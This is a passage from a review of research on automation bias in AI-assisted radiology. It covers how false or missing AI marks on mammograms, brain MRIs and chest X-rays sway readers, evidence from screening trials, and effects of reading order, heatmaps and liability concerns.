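The fall of up to 60 percentage points probably overstates the harm compared with reading alone, because correct suggestions must have raised some of the figures in the middle column. The Romanian residents described earlier matched the experts' exact category in only 46.6% of their unaided readings. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Few clinics would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, though the radiologists had no way of knowing that this one was wrong that often.

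Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used a commercial tool and the mistakes it actually made. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with the tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. Each session included readings with and without the tool, so practice could not favour either condition. Half of the scans had at least one false mark, typically on a harmless loop or widening of a vessel, but the radiologists did not know this. They had first seen five sample cases with correct marks and were instructed to look at the marks before the plain images.

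The table shows what they made of the falsely marked vessels. Each group had three readers and gave 30 ratings in each condition.

| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm": without tool, with tool | Recommended a follow-up MRI: without tool, with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19, 7 | 9, 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18, 14 | 7, 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19, 19 | 8, 6 |

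Only the residents' changes were statistically significant. Across all groups, most of the raised ratings were for vessels that the same reader had confidently rated normal without the tool. In the Romanian study, by contrast, residents changed their minds mainly when they had been unsure. Confidence therefore protects readers only partly, at best, from being swayed by the tool.

The tool also helped the residents find more aneurysms, raising the share they detected from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop could be due to chance. Average specificity across all nine readers was 79% with and without the tool, because small rises among the others offset the residents' fall. The average therefore hides any harm that false marks may have caused among the residents.

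In ordinary use, false marks would far outnumber true ones. About 2% of people have an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues take a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% from an earlier review. At those rates, for every 1,000 people scanned, a tool would correctly mark 18 as having an aneurysm and wrongly mark 162.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a vessel the tool had marked, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Another said that the doctors who order the scans become uneasy when they hear of a mark, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Radiologists would still face this pressure even if they learned to judge images better.

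### Missing disease because no alert appeared

Kim and colleagues did not test aneurysms that the tool missed, but many of the people reading scans in their study assumed that its maker had tuned it to miss very few. Researchers could use eye tracking to test whether such an assumption changes how people search an image.

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a study by Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues. Twelve radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI tool while a camera recorded where they looked. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with the tool, though there was no evidence that average sensitivity, specificity or reading time changed. They also looked longer at regions that contained a lesion and, according to AuntMinnie's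 *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, spent less time on the rest of the breast.

Gommers thinks low scores reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases. That saves effort when the tool is right, but if it misses a cancer, radiologists are paying less attention to the part of the image where the cancer lies. The effect may depend on the type of image or display. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists found lesions sooner with the marks on screen but spent longer on the whole image.

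Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when the tool is wrong. Ten readers from the English breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without a tool. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial tool that marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many of the tool's mistakes. It had missed 14 of the cancers and wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women. The other cases were 26 cancers that it marked correctly and six healthy women whose mammograms it left unmarked.

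On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool (about ten of the 14) to 39% with it (five or six). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall, the lowest the statistical test can produce with ten readers. If the researchers compared the results reader by reader, all ten must have done worse with the tool.

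For the 14 healthy women with false marks, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the tool. This is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found among residents. One reason may be that many marks had low scores. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had two marks scoring 35 out of 100 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the tool, but only two did with it. A score of 35 may have reassured readers who were already worried.

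A second explanation is that the readers simply became less willing to recall women in the second round, which would also account for their missing more cancers and raising fewer false alarms. Every reader worked without the tool first, so the study cannot separate the tool's effect from that of a second reading. The eye-tracking results are some evidence that the tool was responsible. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' search changed only on cases where the tool's output was wrong. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the tool and 0.47 without it.

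That difference, though, amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. It seems unlikely to nearly halve detection on its own, so the readers probably also looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because they weren't marked.

The study's 32-point figure is not a reliable estimate for clinics. The study was small, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening. The tool was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. The readers had little experience reading images with AI. In a clinic, people who rarely see the tool fail might trust it more than these readers did.

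*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a similar but smaller change in Sweden. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the study, read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They worked in pairs and discussed any suspicious findings, first without a tool and six weeks later with one. With the tool, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Both moved towards the tool's own figures of 69% and 96%.

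In individual readings, the radiologists changed 168 assessments from positive to negative and only six the other way. Of the 168, 111 were correct and 57 were wrong because the women had cancer. Nearly all were borderline cases that the radiologists had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. They were more likely to abandon a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as distorted tissue, than when they had seen calcifications. In real screening, where cancer is rare, almost all such changes would be correct. But the unaided reading always came first, which is a weakness this study shares with the English one.

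### Rejecting an output that is right

Experiments that focus on wrong outputs can show over-trust but reveal little about under-trust. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is more useful here because it included both right and wrong outputs. The radiologists moved their probability estimates towards the tool's output, but not far enough, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". Seeing the output improved the performance of radiologists who had been uncertain and worsened that of radiologists who had been confident.

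Clinicians can under-trust a tool in this way without feeling that they have rejected its output. For example, if a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, the odds are 0.25. If the tool's output, given what the radiologist has already seen, should multiply those odds by 6, they rise to 1.5, a 60% chance. A radiologist who gives the output half its proper weight in the earlier formula multiplies the odds by the square root of 6, about 2.4, and arrives at 38%. If the threshold for treatment is 50%, the patient goes untreated, even though the radiologist believes they took the output into account.

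These results and the experiments on over-trust can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A reader who gives a good tool exactly the right weight will still do worse with it than without it on the cases where it is wrong. A fall in accuracy on those cases therefore shows that readers use the tool, but not that they rely on it too much. To show over-reliance, researchers would have to compare the weight readers give the tool with the weight it deserves, as Agarwal and colleagues did, although their model dates from 2019.

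*Learning from an Unknown DGP* found the same neglect when the AI gave its recommendations in words rather than numbers. Participants who believed the AI was more accurate gave it more weight. This is only an association, but it suggests that telling readers a tool's true error rates could change their behaviour.

Average under-trust also hides large differences between people. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) compared 140 radiologists' errors with and without a tool across 15 kinds of chest X-ray finding. Error was the distance between a radiologist's probability estimate and the reference standard, on a scale of 0 to 100. With the tool, average error fell by 1.4 points for the radiologist who benefited most and rose by 1.3 for the one who fared worst. When radiologists judged only whether an X-ray was abnormal,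 the effects ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse. Some of this spread is chance, but substantial differences remained after Yu and colleagues corrected for it.

Yu and colleagues could not predict which radiologists would benefit from the tool. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools made no significant difference. Nor did skill without the tool, when they measured skill and benefit on separate cases. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more, but a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will usually do better on them next time, with or without help. The tool's errors mattered more, and radiologists gained less the further its prediction was from the truth.

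Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, suggests that self-knowledge is a better predictor of who benefits from the tool. He reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists in the Agarwal experiment. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closest to their actual accuracy improved most with the tool. This makes sense, because readers have to know when their own opinion is weak to defer to the tool at the right moment. But Martin did not test whether improving people's self-knowledge would increase the benefit.

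*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) covers more than 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists read in their daily work as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive outputs and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive outputs at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive outputs, while others accepted nearly all of them.

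The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust a good tool, or that they had stopped checking it. We can't tell which from the agreement rate alone, because it doesn't show which of the rejected outputs were right. Later scans provide only weak evidence on this. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the tool had not found and the patient had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the tool found no clot in 54% of the later scans. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved real clots by then.

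### How far experience protects a reader

Dratsch's experiment and the aneurysm study both suggest that experienced readers are less often misled by wrong outputs, but the first had only five very experienced radiologists and the second only three neuroradiologists. Even the five in Dratsch's experiment chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The English readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still found far fewer of the cancers that the tool missed.

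Experience may protect readers against a tool's false marks more than against its missing ones. A neuroradiologist who has seen hundreds of vessel loops can recognise one that the tool has wrongly marked. When the tool misses a finding, the same knowledge helps only if the reader looks in the right place and takes the finding seriously. This explanation fits the results, but no study here tested both kinds of error on readers at several levels of experience. Hall quotes Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who warns that experienced radiologists used to a tool performing well may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

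In the Swedish study, readers in one position changed 21% of their positive assessments to negative after seeing the tool's output, and readers in the other changed 41%. The paper contradicts itself on which position had the more experienced readers, so the study cannot show whether experience affects how often readers make such changes.

Experience also affects how much clinicians can gain from a tool. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a 2025 Singapore study, found that a tool raised junior residents' sensitivity from 56.9% to 61.6% and senior residents' from 55.4% to 64.1%. Consultants' sensitivity rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the tool, the residents found fewer cancers than consultants did without it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review,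 also found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, though many had only one reader at a given experience level. Yu and colleagues found no such pattern in their much larger group.

"Experience" can mean years of work or skill at a particular task, and a clinician can have one without the other. In a 2026 study of American mammography, described below, general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and breast specialists had 11. The general radiologists found more cancers with a tool than without it, while the specialists showed no significant change. A clinic should not exempt senior staff from training on wrong outputs, especially those who read a given type of image only occasionally.

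### Results from screening programmes

The large studies show that screening programmes with AI find more cancers, even though readers perform much worse when a tool is wrong.

| Study | Comparison | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women, without and with the tool | Women recalled or specificity, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised trial, 105,934 women | 5.0, 6.4 | Specificity 98.5%, 98.5% |
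| PRAIM, Germany | Observational, 461,818 women | 5.7, 6.7 | 38.3, 37.4 recalled per 1,000 |
| General radiologists, United States | Ordinary care before and after the tool, 60 general radiologists | 3.8, 5.0 | 90.6, 104 recalled per 1,000 |

MASAI provides the best evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. The tool sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious findings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, gives the final results. They concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next one. These include the cancers that a radiologist would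 miss by trusting the tool when it marks nothing.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the tool and 1.76 without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) calls this a 12% reduction, but the trial's uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial shows that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance, but it does not prove an improvement. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists may have caught some of the remaining extra cancers earlier than the next screening round would have, and some might never have caused symptoms.

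The German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), compared examinations that at least one of two radiologists had read with a tool to those that both had read without it. The radiologists chose when to use the tool, and some preferred to use it for mammograms it had already tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but this is weaker than randomisation. Some of the researchers also worked for the tool's maker. Much of the increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, for which the detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women.

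PRAIM recorded how radiologists responded to the tool. If a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the tool rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and the discovery of 204 cancers. They rejected the other 1,156. Nobody yet knew how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, so the rejections may include many sound decisions, some serious under-trust, or both.

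The study also allows a rough test for over-trust. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 that the tool had rated the same way. At that rate, the AI group would have had about 36. Radiologists may have found fewer because the tag made them less careful. However, both groups sent about 5% of these mammograms to a discussion between radiologists, which counts against a general drop in vigilance. The cancer counts are also small, and the way radiologists chose their cases could explain the difference.

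Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes the workflow used in the American study, which was published in July 2026. Breast specialists took a second look at mammograms that the tool found suspicious but the first reader had not recalled. When both groups used this workflow, general radiologists detected cancer at about the same rate as specialists. The manufacturer's statement, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), specifies that these rates are adjusted. Based on the adjusted rates, there were roughly 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

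The manufacturer's staff led the study, and the radiologists knew that a specialist might check their work, which may have changed how often they recalled women. The study supports the claim that the workflow finds more cancers, but the researchers had no data on interval cancers or missed cancers, so it cannot show what happens to the cancers that the tool misses.

### How a tool can help overall and still cause misses

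In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, contrasts the American and English studies and argues that their results differ because of the human reader. Readers do differ, but the mix of cases could produce both results even if every reader behaved the same way.

Let q be the share of cancers that the tool marks, g the gain in readers' sensitivity on those cancers, and l the loss on the cancers it leaves unmarked. Then

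net change in sensitivity = q × g − (1 − q) × l

The invented screening round had 60 cancers, and the tool flagged 51 of them (85%). Suppose readers gain 10 percentage points on the flagged cancers and lose 32 points on the rest, as the English readers did. The second row of the table uses a tool that flags only 65% of cancers, as in the English test.

| Share of cancers marked | Extra cancers found among those marked | Cancers lost among those not marked | Net change |
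|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 60 (85%) | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 more found |
| 39 of 60 (65%) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 2.8 fewer found |

In the first row, a trial would correctly show that the tool helps, and an experiment on the nine unmarked cancers would correctly show that it does harm. When the tool marks 85% of cancers, a gain of about 6 points on those cancers is enough to offset the losses on the rest, but when it marks 65%, the gain must be about 17 points. A tool that deteriorates after a new mammography machine arrives could therefore start to do more harm than good, even though its users read exactly as before.

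Elnaeem cites a pathology study in which a deep-learning assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. The review also notes that no comparable experiment has given ultrasound operators deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning, so it is unknown how much their performance would suffer.

The screening programmes also had safeguards that most laboratory tests lack. MASAI kept two radiologists for high-risk mammograms, the German programme normally had two for every woman, and the American workflow added a specialist. Their results apply to the tool together with these safeguards, so a clinic that buys the same software for a radiologist working alone cannot assume the same benefit.

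An overall gain also does not help the patients who are worse off with the tool. In the first row of the table, about three women have a cancer that a reader misses with the tool but would have found without it, and the five who benefit are different women. Reducing those misses would increase the overall gain, which is a reason to train readers on disease the tool leaves unmarked even when its average results are good.

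### Harm to patients

An investigator can attribute a patient's harm to over-trust only by showing that the disease was visible, the tool's output was wrong, and the clinician would have made a better decision without it. The last point is the hardest to show because many clinics display the output from the start and don't record the clinician's independent opinion. Reader experiments solve this problem by using old images, but no patient's treatment depends on those readings.

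Trials can detect harm only as a difference between groups. MASAI rules out a large rise in interval cancers, but some of the 82 in the AI group may be cancers that a radiologist missed because there was no alert. In the hospital system that introduced the embolism tool, patients' death rate did not change, while radiologists' monthly workload nearly doubled. The unchanged death rate suggests that the tool had no large effect on patients, but deaths are an insensitive measure because many patients scanned for a clot do not have one or die of something else.

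False alerts cause harm through the tests that follow. In the aneurysm study, false marks more than doubled the residents' recommendations for a follow-up MRI, from 9 to 21. Their recommendations for catheter angiography, an invasive artery examination that can cause complications, stayed at one. These residents' patients would probably have had extra scans and spent months worrying about an aneurysm that did not exist.

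A correct alert can still lead to harm. Some of the extra ductal carcinoma in situ found in the German study may be overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled the patient. A woman treated for such a cancer is harmed even though the tool and the reader were both right about what the image showed, so training readers to judge outputs better would not prevent this.

Harm from trusting a tool too little is at least as hard to see as harm from trusting it too much, because a clinician who rejects a true alert makes the same decision as one who never had the tool. PRAIM is unusual because it recorded each rejection. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years, which should show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were early signs of cancer.

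## Reading order, display and rules for disagreement

Before training anyone, a department has to decide when readers see the model's output, how the screen shows it, and what readers must do after disagreeing with it. These decisions affect every examination, even when a tired reader has forgotten the training.

### When the reader sees the output

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* names three reading orders. In concurrent use, the tool's output is on the screen from the start. In second-reader use, the output appears only after an unaided reading. A stricter form of this withholds the output until the reader has recorded an opinion. In first-reader use, the tool picks out places on the image and the reader examines those.

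Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever opinion or number came first. Readers may anchor on the model's output if they see it first, or on their own opinion if they record that first, so neither order removes the problem.

The most detailed direct comparison comes from animal medicine. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the machine-learning tool's output at once, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers, which they could then change. The tool gave each finding a confidence figure and flagged those at 60% or above.

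| | Output shown at once | Output shown after a recorded opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that readers marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Findings missed | 16% | 17% |
| Accuracy when the tool was right (clear-cut findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the tool was wrong (clear-cut findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which readers found the tool useful | 36% | 17% |

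Readers anchored on the output most clearly in borderline cases. Those who saw the output from the start marked 20% of findings as present when the tool's confidence was just below 60%, and 48% when it was just above. Among readers who recorded an opinion first, the share rose from 25% to 40%. The flag had little extra influence on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because readers examined those carefully in either order.

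The readers who answered first stuck to their own answers, changing only 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those on which they and the tool had disagreed. The tool alone was right on 94% of findings, more than either group of readers, so ignoring it reduced their accuracy. At face value, showing the output from the start raised accuracy by 2 points when the tool was right and lowered it by 4 when it was wrong, so it would give the better average whenever the tool is right more than two-thirds of the time. But with 19 readers these differences could be due to chance, and an average counts a missed minor finding the same as a missed cancer.

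A 2026 study of mammography found even less difference between the two reading orders. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Pesapane, the Milan radiologist, and his colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. In 30% of them, the researchers secretly moved the tool's BI-RADS category up or down by one. When the radiologists saw the tool's output first, they followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after their own first reading, they revised towards the wrong category in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

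These two figures aren't fully comparable, because some radiologists in the first group would have chosen the wrong category anyway. But a first opinion clearly gave less protection here than among the veterinary radiologists. A suggestion one category away can seem reasonable and is easy to accept, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to switch between "absent" and "present".

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a 2023 review, found two direct comparisons of second-reader and concurrent use for lung nodules on CT. Sensitivity was about 2 percentage points higher when radiologists used the tool as a second reader. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide from the same year, calls the evidence on this question limited and its results varied.

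The usual objection to second-reader use is that it takes longer. The 2023 review found that on CT, concurrent use shortened reporting time and second-reader use lengthened it. Fogliato and colleagues also expected a delay but found none, with an average of about 190 seconds per image in both groups, probably because their readers spent little time on the output once they had answered. A thorough second search through hundreds of CT slices takes longer than a glance at a list of flags. In Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study, readers looked at the tool's marks before the plain images, and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Residents saved the most time, 64 seconds per scan, but they were also the group that false marks misled.

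The direct evidence therefore doesn't settle the choice. The main argument for recording a first opinion is an inference that the absence of an alert can't make readers search less carefully if they haven't yet seen the tool's output. This matters most in screening, where the disease is rare and easy to miss. In an emergency department, the time saved by concurrent use may matter more, and in live ultrasound or endoscopy, the output usually has to appear during the examination to be useful.

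A department that hides the tool's output has to hide it everywhere. If the tool sorts the worklist, readers can tell from an examination's position at the top that there is an alert.

### Tests of boxes and heatmaps

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested the effects of outlining the suspicious region with a box and of keeping the AI output in the patient's file, both of which a department can often control. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The AI output was simulated, and the researchers made it wrong for 12 patients, 4 with cancer and 8 without. The table covers only those 12.

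| Condition | Cancers missed when the output was "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the output was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No output | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Output kept in the file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Output deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Output kept in the file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The box was associated with fewer missed cancers, which is odd because it appeared only on images that the tool called abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on those images and left radiologists more attention for the rest. Practice is at least as likely an explanation, because the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times. The analysis also covered only five radiologists, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings out of 20.

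Pesapane's team tested heatmaps, which they made with a common method called Grad-CAM. The network's later layers record how strongly each of many learned features appears at each place on a coarse grid. The software works out how much the score would rise if each feature were stronger, and combines the two:

heat at a place = max(0, Σ wₖ × Aₖ)

Here Aₖ is the strength of feature k at that place, and wₖ is the average effect of that feature on the score. The software then stretches the grid over the image. In one common design, each cell of the grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the heatmap can't trace a tiny calcification. The heatmap also shows only where the features were, so a harmless vessel that the model has misclassified as a tumour will be highlighted just as a tumour would.

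In the Milan study, adding heatmaps cut the share of wrong categories that radiologists followed from 36.1% to 17.8% when the output came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced pair improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% with the output first. But even with heatmaps, the radiologists decided wrongly in 63 of 360 manipulated readings (17.5%). The benefit was also smaller in the adjusted analysis, where the odds of following a wrong category shown first fell by 44%, compared with about 62% in the raw counts.

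*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) had a less encouraging result and far more participants. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw image explanations.

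| Output | Change from 73.0% accuracy without a tool |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with a range of uncertainty from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better. The researchers had made the faults easy to see. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased model's explanations highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and that she had expected clinicians to notice. Two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that a model could be biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so many may not have thought to check.

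Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared "local" explanations of AI advice, which put a box around the abnormality, with "global" ones, which showed similar images from earlier patients. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays and looked at each image before the advice appeared. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that when the advice was right, physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were correct in 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

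Boxes also led physicians to accept advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, and the physicians were not always aware of this. Looking at the image first evidently did not keep most of them from following wrong advice. They did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and the study can't show whether doing so would have helped.

### Why the findings on explanations differ

One reason is that both studies in which a display reduced errors when the model's output was wrong, Bernstein's and Pesapane's, tested that display last, on images the readers had already seen. Jabbour and colleagues assigned explanations at random and found no clear benefit. Their result is the most trustworthy of the three because of the random assignment, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

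The wrong outputs also arose differently. Pesapane's team altered the category after the tool had produced it. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, they showed what the tool had responded to, and a reader might notice that a faint, scattered pattern did not fit a high category. When a tool makes a genuine mistake, the heatmap and the wrong score come from the same calculation, so they will often be consistent. Readers may therefore catch fewer errors with heatmaps in a clinic than they did in Milan.

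The apparent benefit of an explanation also depends on what a study compares it with. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the tool's prediction, and only to 88.5% when a heatmap was added. Comparing the prediction and heatmap together with no tool would have made the heatmap appear responsible for a gain that came mostly from the prediction. Other studies never include a wrong output. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations helped, but all the advice in it was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often will look like an improvement.

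Finally, an explanation is useful only to someone who can check it. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment with photographs of skin conditions. Lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% when they saw a wrong diagnosis and by 21.1% when a language model had also written reasons for it. Primary care physicians resisted wrong reasons better. They were no more accurate with reasons than with the diagnosis alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were not radiologists, while Pesapane's readers were breast specialists, but this difference in expertise can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists in the 2024 study trusted boxes as quickly as other physicians did.

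The format of written explanations also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model listed possible diagnoses, the format doctors know best.

These results support the earlier advice to use boxes and heatmaps only to locate a finding. Before switching on a new display, a department should test it on cases the tool is known to get wrong, since staff can learn almost nothing about the risk from cases it gets right.

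### Accuracy reminders and coloured signals

A display can also show how much to rely on the output. After his experiment with false BI-RADS categories, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output and making readers feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, but the experiment did not test either measure.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial used written cases and advice from a language model, ChatGPT-5.1, rather than an imaging tool. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six cases and could consult the advice as they wished. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases.

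The method gave physicians a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and a signal for each case. The signal was a number and a traffic-light colour based on the average rating that three different language models gave the advice. Physicians in the control group saw only the advice. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in marked the reasoning, and the group with reminders and signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

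This is reasonable evidence that such signals can improve the use of written advice. The physicians received both parts together, so we can't tell from the trial which one worked. The case signal may not carry over to images, because it drew on three other models, which could detect ChatGPT's errors. An imaging tool's own uncertainty figure comes from the model that made the error and can be reassuringly low, as it was for the 52-year-old woman whose cancer the Dutch model missed. A green light beside a wrong output could then do more harm than no light. An imaging department that wanted to copy the trial would need a second, separately developed model, and none of these studies tried that.

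The reminder is easier to copy. A line beside the tool's output could give its local record, such as "about 1 alert in 20 is cancer; about 15 cancers in 100 get no alert". The first figure guards against undue alarm when there is an alert, and the second against false reassurance when there is none.

### Records and the fear of liability

In Bernstein's X-ray study, radiologists sent more of the falsely flagged patients for CT when they believed the output would stay in the file. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it appeared even though the experiment carried no risk of a lawsuit. Following a false alert leads to an unnecessary scan, while overruling a true alert leaves a record that a lawyer can later show a jury. Agreeing with the output is therefore safer for the reader even when it is worse for the patient. Radiologists in the aneurysm study also described this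 pressure.

Deleting outputs would relieve that pressure but also destroy the evidence a department needs to find out why a cancer was missed, and local law may require the department to keep them. Changing the reading order is a better-supported remedy. In a 2026 study by Bernstein's team, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the images once, with the output already on the screen, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read them first without the output and then again with it.

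In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes this as a trade-off between legal risk and reading time that each practice has to settle for itself. He also reports that in other experiments, people blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality the tool had flagged than for missing one without a tool, and that telling them the tool's error rate reduced the blame. Keeping a record of the tool's error rates may therefore protect a department's staff as well as inform them.

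Mock jurors decide an invented case in a short sitting, without lengthy arguments from lawyers or an injured patient in the room, so the percentages won't predict real verdicts. The study also doesn't show that reading twice prevents misses. Reading twice could even add to a reader's legal risk if they record a suspicion, drop it because the tool raised no alert, and turn out to have been right the first time, because they will have documented their own mistake.

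### A rule for disagreement

Without a rule, readers handle disagreement with the tool inconsistently. The veterinary radiologists who saw the output at once wanted a colleague's opinion on 22% of the critical findings they had identified but the tool had not flagged, compared with 9% for those who had recorded their own opinion first. A department that asks for a recorded first opinion therefore can't count on readers to reconsider it, and needs a rule that requires them to.

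The rule below assumes that the reader has recorded a first opinion.

1. Look again. If the tool has marked a place that the reader passed over, the reader examines that place at full size and on earlier images. If the reader saw something and the tool raised no alert, the reader returns to the finding and judges it as if there were no tool. The alerts in the German screening programme worked like the first half of this step, and the second looks they prompted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

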